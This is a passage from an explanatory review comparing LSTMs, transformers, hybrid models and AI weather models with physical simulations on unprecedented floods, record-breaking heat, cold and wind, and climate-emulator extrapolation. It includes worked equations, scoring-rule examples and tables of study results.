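| Crossformer | 0.73 | 0.63 | −6.76% |

This is a ranking reversal by the definition used so far, but a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence for one. The article gives one figure per model, with no spread across the three groups of basins or across seeds. Crossformer is also the best of nine similar transformers, and the top scorer in such a group will often look slightly better than it is. The tuning was unequal too, because the LSTM kept settings from earlier hydrological studies, while the transformers got new settings chosen on validation years from these same basins. It's hard to tell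 which side this favoured, since the earlier studies had developed the LSTM's settings partly on the same 531 basins. But different settings could plausibly move a score by 0.01.

The loss of the LSTM's lead is much better supported. On new basins, its KGE fell by 0.18 and Crossformer's by 0.10, which erased the LSTM's lead of 0.07. The LSTM's score in known basins therefore gives an engineer little reason to prefer it for rivers without gauges. There is not much more reason to prefer Crossformer, whose training produced about 13 times the carbon emissions.

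The difference is larger for high flows. If the highest flows in a basin averaged 20 mm a day, a bias of −14.13% would put them at about 17.2 and one of −6.76% at about 18.6. Liu and colleagues report that some transformers already had this advantage in known basins, so the new basins probably did not cause a reversal. The LSTM led on overall error, while some transformers came closer on the highest flows. In *Transformers vs. Recurrent Models for Estimating Forest Gross Primary Production*, Montero, Mahecha and colleagues (2025) report a similar division for forest productivity at 19 European sites. An LSTM had the lower median error overall (0.137 against 0.145), and a transformer had the lower error during stress-induced declines (0.326 against 0.370).

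The ranking also depends on what information the models receive. When Liu and colleagues supplied recent river flows as well as weather data, the LSTM led the best transformer by 0.08 a day ahead, but by only 0.01 with a lag of 30 days. When they supplied only past flows, the transformers did better than the LSTM at longer range. Seven days ahead, the transformer Pyraformer had a KGE of 0.32 and the LSTM 0.15. Neither model would be much use for flood warnings at that accuracy, so this reversal matters little when choosing a warning system.

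### Floods withheld from training

A model tested on a new basin may still face only ordinary floods. To test it on floods larger than those in its training data, hydrologists can withhold the large floods from training. They describe a flood's rarity by its return period. Each year, a river has a one in five chance of exceeding its five-year flood and a one in a hundred chance of exceeding its hundred-year flood.

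In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) estimated return periods for 498 American basins by fitting a statistical distribution to each river's annual peak flows. They trained models only on years when peak flow did not exceed the five-year flood, and tested them on years with larger floods. The test covered 1,260 basin-years with peaks between the 5-year and 25-year flood, 185 between 25 and 50 years, 91 between 50 and 100, and 84 beyond 100.

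Frame and colleagues compared an LSTM with two established models. The Sacramento model is a conceptual model, which represents a basin as a few connected stores of water with simple equations for the flow between them. The US National Water Model simulates the physical processes in more detail. The researchers found that the Sacramento model's accuracy deteriorated faster than the LSTM's as floods became rarer, although many hydrologists had expected networks trained on data alone to fail first on unprecedented floods.

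*Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* (2023) corrects a mistake in the code that divided the data. The code had swapped the month and the day, so each hydrological year started on 10 January instead of 1 October. In the corrected results, the networks and the Sacramento model lose accuracy at similar rates as floods become rarer, although the networks still outperform the Sacramento model on all nine measures in every band. The National Water Model has the smallest errors for floods beyond the 25-year level, but the comparison is unfair because the model's developers calibrated it on a continuous period that includes large floods and falls within the test years.

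The LSTM still outperformed the Sacramento model on floods outside its training range, but the corrected results no longer support the stronger claim that the LSTM's performance declines less as conditions become more extreme.

### Forcing the network to conserve water

An LSTM can lose water. Nothing in its equations requires the rain that enters a basin to leave it again or stay in storage. Frame and colleagues therefore also tested a mass-conserving LSTM, whose memory cells hold millimetres of water. One gate divides each day's rain among the cells in shares that add up to 1, and another releases a fraction of each cell's water:

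water in cell = old storage + share × rain

outflow = fraction × water in cell

new storage = (1 − fraction) × water in cell

Suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 mm of water, and 100 mm of rain falls. If the first cell takes 70% of the rain and the second takes 30%, they then hold 100 and 40 mm. If they release 50% and 10% of their water, the river gets 54 mm and 86 mm stay in storage, which accounts for all 140 mm. The full model can also move water between cells, and it sends losses such as evaporation to a cell whose outflow doesn't count towards the river.

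The mass-conserving network did worse than the ordinary LSTM on the withheld floods. Frame and colleagues had expected the constraint to help with unprecedented rain, since the network would have to account for the extra water. They explain the result by arguing that a constraint can only remove solutions a network could otherwise learn, so it helps only if it makes a good solution easier to find. This finding comes from the test with the faulty split, and the correction doesn't discuss it separately, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison with the Sacramento model.

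Errors in the rainfall data are another possible reason. Gauges can miss part of a storm, and a network that must conserve water cannot then produce the observed flood. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, show two large floods in Oregon in which more water left the basin than was recorded falling on it as rain. Melting snow may account for some of the difference. An ordinary LSTM can learn to compensate for rainfall records that are regularly too low.

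### A hybrid on the same test

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the withheld-flood test on 531 basins with a hybrid model. Its physical part is HBV, a conceptual model with stores for snow, soil moisture and groundwater. An LSTM takes weather data as input and sets HBV's parameters, and HBV calculates the flow. The hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV and averages their outputs, so the LSTM produces 210 numbers: 13 parameters for each copy and two for the timing of the combined flow.

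Over the whole test period, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV alone 0.64. The LSTM remained slightly better for floods up to the 25-year level. Above that level, the models were about equal, and their ranking changed with the random seed. Across the three rarest bands and five seeds, the hybrid had the lower median error seven times and the LSTM three times, with four ties. None of the models was satisfactory for the rarest floods, where errors were close to 60%.

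Which model did better varied by region, which the averages don't show. In the dry centre of the country, the LSTM did better. Short, intense storms there can send water straight over the surface into the river, while HBV passes all water through its stores first, which flattens the peak. In the wet Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better on floods beyond the hundred-year level. Of the ten basins there with the largest errors, seven had floods above 83.9 mm a day, the highest value this LSTM could produce in any weather.

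Other comparisons leave the ranking unsettled. A 2024 study by Song and others used a slightly different version of the withheld-flood test and found that a similar hybrid outperformed the LSTM. The choice of network inside a hybrid also matters. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) reports that a hybrid with an LSTM was better than one with a convolutional network at predicting flows several days ahead. The convolutional version had performed better in the same group's earlier study of predictions one step ahead. The LSTM's design changed between the two studies, so the difference in forecast range may not fully explain the reversal. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (2026) cites a study whose title states that hybrids generalise better to a warmer climate than either physical or purely data-driven models.

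### Why an LSTM has a highest possible flood

The limit of 83.9 mm a day follows from the LSTM's equations. For each memory unit on each day, the network calculates

input gate i = σ(Wᵢx + Uᵢh′ + bᵢ)

forget gate f = σ(W_f x + U_f h′ + b_f)

output gate o = σ(Wₒx + Uₒh′ + bₒ)

new content g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h′ + b_g)

memory c = f·c′ + i·g

unit's output h = o·tanh(c)

Here x is the day's input, including rainfall, and h′ and c′ are the outputs and memory from the day before. W, U and b are learned weights. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Since o is below 1 and tanh(c) lies between −1 and 1, every h also lies between −1 and 1, however much rain falls.

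In the usual design for rivers, the final layer is a weighted sum of these outputs:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The sum would be largest if every h reached 1 where its weight is positive and −1 where its weight is negative. So the prediction can never exceed

b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Researchers usually train the network on standardised flows, so they convert the result back by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the training flows and adding their average. If the absolute weights add up to 13.8, b is 0.2, the average flow is 3 mm a day and the standard deviation is 5 mm a day, the ceiling is 3 + 5 × (13.8 + 0.2) = 73 mm a day. These four inputs are invented, but a real network trained on Swiss rivers has the same ceiling.

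The network's bounded unit outputs and linear final layer put a ceiling on the flow it can predict, and the learned weights determine how high that ceiling is. In practice a network may not get near it, because every unit would have to reach its extreme at once and in the right direction. An ordinary HBV model has no such ceiling because its stores can hold any amount of water, and the mass-conserving LSTM has none because its outflow grows with its storage. The mass-conserving LSTM still performed poorly on withheld floods, so removing the ceiling doesn't by itself make a model accurate.

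### Design rainfall on Swiss rivers

Withholding floods probably lowers the highest flow an LSTM can predict, because the network never has to produce a large flow in training. Engineers building a real warning system would train on every flood on record. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks*, therefore left the floods in the training data and changed the rainfall at test time.

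They trained five LSTMs with 64 units each, and a hybrid of the same kind as above, on 196 Swiss catchments. The largest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day, during a flood in central Switzerland in August 2005. The LSTMs' average ceiling was only 73 mm a day, even though the training data included 66 days with higher flows and the networks went through each of them 20 times.

For the test, Baste and colleagues used design rainfall, statistical estimates of rare storms that engineers use to size dams and drains. They chose 25 catchments with a weather station inside or nearby and found 201 days of very heavy rain. They replaced the rain on those days with the rainfall amounts expected once in 50, 100 and 300 years.

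The LSTMs simulated a maximum flow of 60 mm a day, after 304 mm of rain in one day. The maximum did not rise even with 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, which is far more than is realistic. The hybrid reached 144 mm a day. The table shows how much the rainfall and the simulated peaks increased from the 50-year to the 300-year storm.

| Catchments | Rainfall | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
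| The three with the highest runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| All 25, largest event in each | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the three wettest cases, the LSTM's peak flow per millimetre of rain fell by about a quarter. Hydrologists would generally expect this ratio to rise or at least hold steady, because more ground becomes saturated as a storm grows. Baste and colleagues chose these three catchments because they show the limit most clearly. Across all 25 catchments, the average ratio fell by about an eighth.

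On real data from the same catchments, the ranking was reversed. Across all 196 catchments, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.84 and the hybrid 0.79. The LSTM was also more accurate on the 201 days of heavy rain as they actually happened, with a root mean square error of 1.08 mm a day against 1.22 for the hybrid. An engineer choosing by ordinary test scores, or even by scores on the heaviest rain in the test period, would have picked the LSTM, whose response flattens out in larger storms.

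### Why the network stops responding before it reaches its ceiling

Baste and colleagues found that saturation of the memory explains only part of the limit. When c is large, tanh(c) is close to 1 and more rain can hardly change it. They counted a unit as saturated when tanh(c) was at least 0.9 or at most −0.9. In Pollegio-Campagna, one of the three catchments, at most 32 of the 64 units were saturated in a one-day storm, whether it was a 50-year or a 300-year storm. A three-day storm raised the figure to about 50.

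In the equations, a unit adds i·g to its memory each day, and i·g is always below 1. A unit that starts the day near zero ends it with c below 1, and tanh(1) is 0.76. For tanh(c) to reach 0.9, c must be about 1.47, so such a unit needs at least two days of rain. If a unit's input gate is already fully open and g is close to 1, another 100 mm of rain changes almost nothing. If the learned weight between rainfall and the input gate is negative, more rain closes the gate. Baste and colleagues found that in most one-day design storms, either the input gate kept the new rain out of the memory or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory held.

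The LSTM in the hybrid also saturates, but its outputs are HBV's parameters. When those parameters stop changing, HBV still calculates flow from the water in its stores. The stores release water in proportion to their contents, so the hybrid's response is nearly linear.

### How much of the limit comes from training

Baste and colleagues also trained larger networks and added 531 American catchments to the training data. All values are in millimetres a day:

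| Units | Training data | Ceiling | Highest simulated flow | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Swiss | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| 64 | Swiss and American | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 | Swiss and American | 193 | 110 | 299 |

Using a larger network and training on more varied data both raised the ceiling, because a larger network has more weights to add up and more varied data include more large floods. The highest simulated flow rose by less and stayed well below flows in the training data. The larger networks' response to heavier rain still flattened out. The comparison between datasets is imperfect because the combined data had fewer input variables.

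The failure is therefore partly one of fitting the training data, since the network cannot reproduce even a flood it was trained on 20 times. The architecture does not fix the ceiling at 73 mm a day, because the final weights could grow during training until the network could reach 183. Baste and colleagues suggest several reasons why the weights don't grow that far. Days above the ceiling made up about 0.01% of the training data. Large floods may also follow different rules from ordinary flow, with water running over the surface instead of through the soil, and learning those rules could make the network worse on the other 99.99% of days. Measurements of rainfall and flow are noisy as well, and minimising squared error can lead a model to underestimate rare peaks.

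Their experiments can't separate these causes. They tried other loss functions, which helped only partly, and they cite work in which giving more weight to high flows improved peak predictions but lowered overall accuracy. Removing the upper limit on the gates would let the memory grow indefinitely and could make training unstable. A newer LSTM variant uses an exponential input gate, but it needs extra stabilising steps that bring back a form of saturation.

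### What design rainfall can and cannot test

The design storms are hypothetical, so there are no measured river flows to compare with the models' predictions. The test therefore can't show whether the hybrid's 144 mm a day is closer to the truth than the LSTM's 60. Baste and colleagues judged the models by whether their response made hydrological sense, which favours a model built from linear stores. If real catchments turn a growing share of rain into runoff as storms get larger, the hybrid's nearly linear response may also be too low. In the withheld-flood test, where observed flows were available, the hybrid also underestimated the largest floods.

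The synthetic storms differ from real ones in other ways. The researchers changed the rainfall but left temperature and sunshine unchanged, which may have created combinations that don't occur in nature. A model's odd response could then be due to the unfamiliar combination rather than the amount of rain. They reduced this problem by altering only days that already had heavy rain. The design values also describe rainfall at a single weather station, whereas the models had trained on averages over whole catchments. In the longer storms, the researchers spread the rain evenly over three or five days.

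These weaknesses cast more doubt on the claim that the hybrid would rank first in a real 300-year flood than on the ceiling, which follows from the network's weights and doesn't depend on the synthetic rain. It's also unclear how transformers would do on such a test. Liu and colleagues measured the transformers' bias on the highest 2% of observed flows, which gives little evidence about storms outside the record.

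Baste and colleagues consider the hybrid more suitable for designing infrastructure, where the calculation must extend beyond any recorded flood. For daily forecasting, they still see strong advantages in the LSTM, especially when it trains on data from many countries. Before using an LSTM for either purpose, an engineer can calculate its ceiling from the final layer's weights and compare it with the largest flood the system has to handle. If the ceiling is lower, the network cannot predict that flood, however high its NSE.

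## Record-breaking weather: learned models against physical simulation

Weather services also have to choose between learned models and physical ones. Physical models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of motion step by step from an estimate of the current weather. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces a single forecast. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. The share of those forecasts that exceed a threshold serves as the estimated probability of exceeding it.

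Learned models start from a similar estimate of the current weather but use a neural network to calculate what comes next. GraphCast uses a graph neural network, which passes information along links between points on the globe. Pangu-Weather and FuXi are transformers. All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The models have no physical equations built in and need far less computing than HRES.

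### The test on broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether the learned models' good results on ordinary weather carry over to unprecedented weather. They counted a heat or wind record whenever a grid cell exceeded its highest value for that calendar month in 1979–2017, the models' training period, and a cold record whenever it fell below its lowest. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

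Across all 2020 weather, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes), and all three learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at the shortest lead times and shrank beyond five days. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

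The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how hot, cold or windy the records were. Their underestimates grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang described them as behaving "as if they had an implicit ceiling". Zhang and colleagues inferred this ceiling from the pattern of errors, whereas the ceiling of the LSTMs in the flood tests follows from their equations.

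Despite their different architectures, GraphCast and the two transformers tended to fail on the same record-breaking events, possibly because they were trained on the same data.

Removing extreme events from the training data tests extrapolation more directly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, another learned weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained some versions on all the data and others without the strongest tropical cyclones. The versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones from any basin could not accurately forecast the most intense storms. A version trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin kept some skill at forecasting them there. The model could apparently transfer what it had learned about strong cyclones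 between basins, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. All versions had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training data.

### Why a perfect forecaster falls short on extreme days

The main objection to the record test is that choosing days for their extreme outcomes puts single-valued forecasts of the mean at a disadvantage. Developers usually train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which is smallest on average when the forecast equals the mean of all the outcomes that could follow. Such a forecast will tend to be too low on days picked because the outcome was very high.

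Suppose the outcome Y is the sum of a signal S, which the forecaster can see, and noise N, which nobody can predict. Both follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast is S. Among days with a given outcome y, the average forecast is

E[S | Y = y] = Cov(S, Y) / Var(Y) × y = y/2

This perfect forecaster predicts 1.5 on average when the outcome is 3, and 2 when it is 4. The shortfall grows from 1.5 to 2 even though the forecasts have no ceiling. High outcomes usually need both a strong signal and luck, which the forecaster can't predict. If we pick days by the forecast instead, the bias disappears, and the outcome averages 3 on days when the forecast is 3.

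The forecaster also predicts too few extremes. In this example, outcomes exceed 3 on about 1.7% of days, but forecasts do so on only about 0.13%. Two of Zhang and colleagues' main findings, the growing shortfall and the missing records, would therefore appear even with a model that had no trouble extrapolating. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) show without assuming normal distributions that, for any fixed information, raising the threshold never reduces the average shortfall.

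The objection explains less about why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that HRES is a different kind of forecast, because it simulates one possible course of the weather and does not shrink towards the mean. In the example, such a run would be S plus noise that is independent of the real noise. It would exceed 3 as often as the real outcome does, which explains why HRES forecast more records. But on days when the outcome is 3, the run also averages 1.5, and its mean squared error is 3.75, compared with 2.75 for the forecast of the mean.

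A single run such as HRES should therefore have larger errors on observed extremes, but its errors were smaller. HRES must have some other advantage, such as better information about the coming weather, a tendency to predict more extreme values, or reference data that favor it. The learned models may also extrapolate worse. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80% of observed heat records, compared with about half if it had differed from the ensemble only by random noise.

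To address the selection problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better than the learned models.

### What a false alarm costs

A later study co-written by Zhang limits the original conclusion. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Aurora, on records set in 2022, using the same reference data for all four. When the researchers measured error only on observed records, HRES generally had the lowest error, as before. When they also counted false alarms, using a threshold-weighted squared error, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times.

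These are the figures for heat records, with all lead times combined:

| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught the most heat records partly because it forecast about 50% more of them than occurred. It forecast almost exactly the right number of wind records, so overforecasting can't explain why it missed fewer of those (62%) than any learned model (at least 90%).

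The score that counts false alarms isn't neutral either, because it favours forecasts that are cautious about predicting values above the threshold. The penalty is 1 if the forecast is one degree below the threshold and the outcome one degree above it, but 3 if the two are reversed. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit users for whom a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. Many public warning services are probably in that position.

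Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how informative each forecast was and how well its values were calibrated. The four models were about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and calibration accounted for most of the differences in score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had taken this approach further by converting every single-valued forecast into a probability distribution. The conversion uses the outcomes that followed similar forecasts, so a model that is always two degrees too cool is not penalized. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed as thresholds rose to record levels. But the method fits the conversion to the same data it uses for scoring, so it measures how informative a forecast could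 be after correction, which may be more than a weather service could achieve on future records.

### Scoring probability forecasts

Ensembles give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes, so they avoid the mismatch between a mean and a single run. Researchers grade such forecasts with proper scores, whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

The Brier score grades the probability p of a single event, such as a heat record:

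Brier score = (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a record is 10%. A forecaster who reports 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. One who exaggerates and reports 30% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13. But on days when a record is broken, the exaggerator scores 0.49 and the honest forecaster scores 0.81. Grading only those days would therefore favor the exaggerator, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

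The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower. 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y is z or lower, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula but integrates only above a chosen threshold, or below it for cold.

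Suppose the record at a site is 40 °C and a forecast gives equal chances to 39 °C and 42 °C. The forecast's cumulative probability, F, is 0 below 39 °C, 0.5 between 39 °C and 42 °C, and 1 from 42 °C upwards. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the CRPS is 3 × 0.5² + 1 × 1² = 1.75. The threshold-weighted version counts only the range above 40 °C, which gives 2 × 0.5² + 1 × 1² = 1.5. If the temperature stays at 38 °C, the weighted score is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, so it still penalizes the false alarm. The score remains proper because researchers fix the threshold from past data before they know the outcome.

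A skill score compares a model with a reference. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the reference's, so a Brier skill of 24% means the model's Brier score is 24% lower than the reference's.

### Ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, which produces each forecast by diffusion, gradually turning random noise into a weather map. WeatherNext 2 was trained directly on the CRPS, so its loss rewarded accurate probabilities rather than an accurate mean. Wessel and colleagues also tested a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble, because weather services rarely issue raw model output. The correction adjusts the ensemble's average and spread in each grid cell, using errors from 2018 and 2019.

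The table shows the Brier skill of 72-hour forecasts of heat records and, for lead times from 12 to 120 hours, the share of observed records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Brier skill | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | (reference) | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

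WeatherNext 2 had similar skill (23%) on the hottest tenth of days, so its advantage did not shrink for more extreme events. It also forecast records at close to the right frequency. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as it forecast, and 1.48 times as often as the raw ECMWF ensemble forecast.

A simple statistical correction removed most of the physical simulation's apparent failure in the last column. The raw forecasts were too close together and mostly too cool. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, so it was not as good as the last column suggests. An ensemble can always miss fewer records by spreading its forecasts more widely. The Brier score penalises this, and both learned ensembles did better on it than the corrected one.

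In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, the preprint of the record study, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) expected that probabilistic models would likely face similar problems with records. The results for heat are fairly strong evidence against a general failure of that kind.

Wessel and colleagues also tested a hybrid model, NeuralGCM. It does not produce surface temperature, so they used its forecasts of air temperature higher in the atmosphere. NeuralGCM beat ECMWF's ensemble at most thresholds in 2020, but on records the difference was not statistically significant.

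### Deeper records, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles over land in 2022, on a coarser grid and with lead times of two to ten days. They measured depth, or how far the weather went past the old record, in standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in that month's local extreme. The threshold is the old record at depth 0 and two standard deviations beyond it at depth 2.

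For heat at 48 hours, the four ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's at depth 0 and 55% to 62% better at depth 2. Their advantage grew with depth, whereas an implicit ceiling would be expected to shrink it. But only 28 observations in the whole year reached depth 2. Each observation is one grid cell at one time, and several probably came from the same heatwave.

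Most of the gain at depth 2 also came from cases where no such record occurred. ECMWF's ensemble forecast heat this extreme about eight times as often as it happened, and the learned ensembles raised fewer false alarms. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score was 61% better than ECMWF's, but its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse on the 28 observed cases. Avoiding false alarms is useful in a warning system, but it doesn't show that a model predicts extreme heat well when it occurs.

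At 48 hours, all four learned ensembles scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on the 203 observed cold records at depth 2. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score on these cases was 0.38, about half of ECMWF's 0.74 (lower is better).

For wind, the learned ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's ensemble shrank. At 48 hours and depth 0, three of the four beat it by 16% to 19%, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. At ten days and depth 2, only ArchesWeatherGen was still ahead, and WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were each about 5% behind.

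ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast allow a rough comparison of architectures. ArchesWeatherGen includes a transformer, and U-Cast uses a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a map in stages and then expands it again. At 48 hours and depth 0, ArchesWeatherGen led 41% to 38% for cold and 19% to 16% for wind. The two also differ in their losses and in how they generate ensembles, so these small gaps may not come from the architecture.

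### When the reference data decide the ranking

To score a global forecast, researchers need to know what the weather was in every grid cell, including those without a weather station. They usually take it from ERA5 or from ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather used to start HRES forecasts. The two datasets often differ on extremes. Using the same thresholds for both, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking heat cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases were in both.

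In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice: they scored the learned models against ERA5 and scored HRES against ECMWF's analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the same models' forecasts for 2020, comparing all of them with each dataset in turn. The table gives the errors at 48 hours on records identified in ERA5, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind. Each pair of columns covers the same forecasts and selected cases, and differs only in the data used to measure the error.

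| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.268 | 0.873 | 1.350 | 1.164 |
| GraphCast | 1.420 | 1.402 | 1.588 | 1.508 |
| FuXi | 1.422 | 1.486 | 1.501 | 1.434 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.481 | 1.423 | 1.597 | 1.526 |

On heat records, HRES moves from last place to first, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.33. When ERA5 is the reference throughout, the four models rank in the same order on ordinary and record heat. On wind records, the ranking is the same with either reference and HRES is always first, so the wind results best support Zhang and colleagues' original finding.

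Scoring the models against different references cannot fully explain HRES's lead on heat. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring every model against the analysis, and HRES still had the smallest errors on records. Biegert and colleagues found the same for 2022, though they note that the analysis arguably favours HRES slightly because ECMWF's physical model helps to produce it.

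The ensemble results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis for their main results. Against ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen fell behind ECMWF's ensemble in Brier score on heat records at 72 hours, though they stayed ahead at 84 hours. In this test, 72-hour forecasts are for night-time over most land areas, and 84-hour forecasts are for daytime. Both models had received further training on ECMWF's analysis and had probably learned its local peculiarities. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against the analysis.

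Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill on records was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16%. These results support the learned models' lead, but the margin at 72 hours is smaller than the 24% in the main result. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. The stations aren't a fully independent check, because both reference datasets use their measurements.

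### Whether the records lay outside the training data

Both ensemble studies cover only 2022, when the Pacific was in a long La Niña and heat records near the equator were scarce. Wessel and colleagues' significance tests account for similar weather on consecutive days, but they can't show how the models would rank in a year with different heatwaves.

The learned ensembles also trained on different years. GenCast-mini's training data end in 2018, U-Cast's in 2019 and WeatherNext 2's in 2021. Wessel and colleagues define records in 2022 by comparison with 1979–2017, which leaves out the later training years. Suppose a town's July record stood at 38 °C at the end of 2017, and the temperature there reached 41 °C in July 2019 and 40 °C in July 2022. The 2022 value counts as a record, although WeatherNext 2 had trained on a higher one. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using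 1979–2021 for comparison. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score for heat at 48 hours was still 21% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, so recent training data are unlikely to explain all of its advantage.

A local record for one month can also be ordinary weather elsewhere or at another time of year. Record heat in March would often be unremarkable in July, and a record in northern France may be a normal summer day in Spain. Global training data includes many such days. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their claim, but it also applies to Zhang and colleagues' test. If most of the records fall within the global range of the training data, neither success nor failure on them proves whether the learned models can extrapolate.

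The cyclone experiment comes closer to answering the question, because the researchers knew which storms were missing from the model's training data. It suggests that learned models can predict extremes that are new to one region but fail on extremes that are new everywhere. Zhang and colleagues mention a real case consistent with this, in which GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, possibly because the rainfall resembled past extremes in other regions.

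In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physical models remain indispensable for the most extreme events. For heat, the ensemble results make that conclusion hard to defend on forecast skill alone, at least against the version of ECMWF's ensemble that ran in 2022, whose resolution ECMWF has since increased. The case for physical models is stronger for wind, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. Physical models also remain necessary because most learned models still take their starting conditions from a physical system such as ECMWF's.

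### Absolute error and relative degradation in climate models

Climate projections require extrapolating further, because greenhouse gas levels later this century may go well beyond the historical range. Full physical climate simulations are slow, so researchers train networks called emulators to reproduce their results. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared three emulators that estimate temperature and precipitation from greenhouse gases and air pollutants. They tested a U-Net; a ConvLSTM, which combines recurrent and convolutional layers; and ClimaX, a transformer pretrained on a large archive of climate simulations.

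The researchers trained all three on simulations of 1850–2014 and measured their baseline error on a randomly withheld tenth of the same period. They then tested all three on 2015–2023 and on two scenarios for the years to 2100, one with deep emission cuts and one with very high emissions. The table shows how much error changed from the baseline in the high-emissions scenario, for simulations from two physical climate models, EC-Earth3 and MPI-ESM1-2-HR.

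| Emulator | Temperature, EC-Earth3 | Temperature, MPI | Precipitation, EC-Earth3 | Precipitation, MPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −3.92% | −2.69% | +7.15% | +4.72% |
| ConvLSTM | −4.57% | −3.37% | +6.74% | +3.53% |
| ClimaX | +8.18% | +6.27% | +8.44% | +6.85% |

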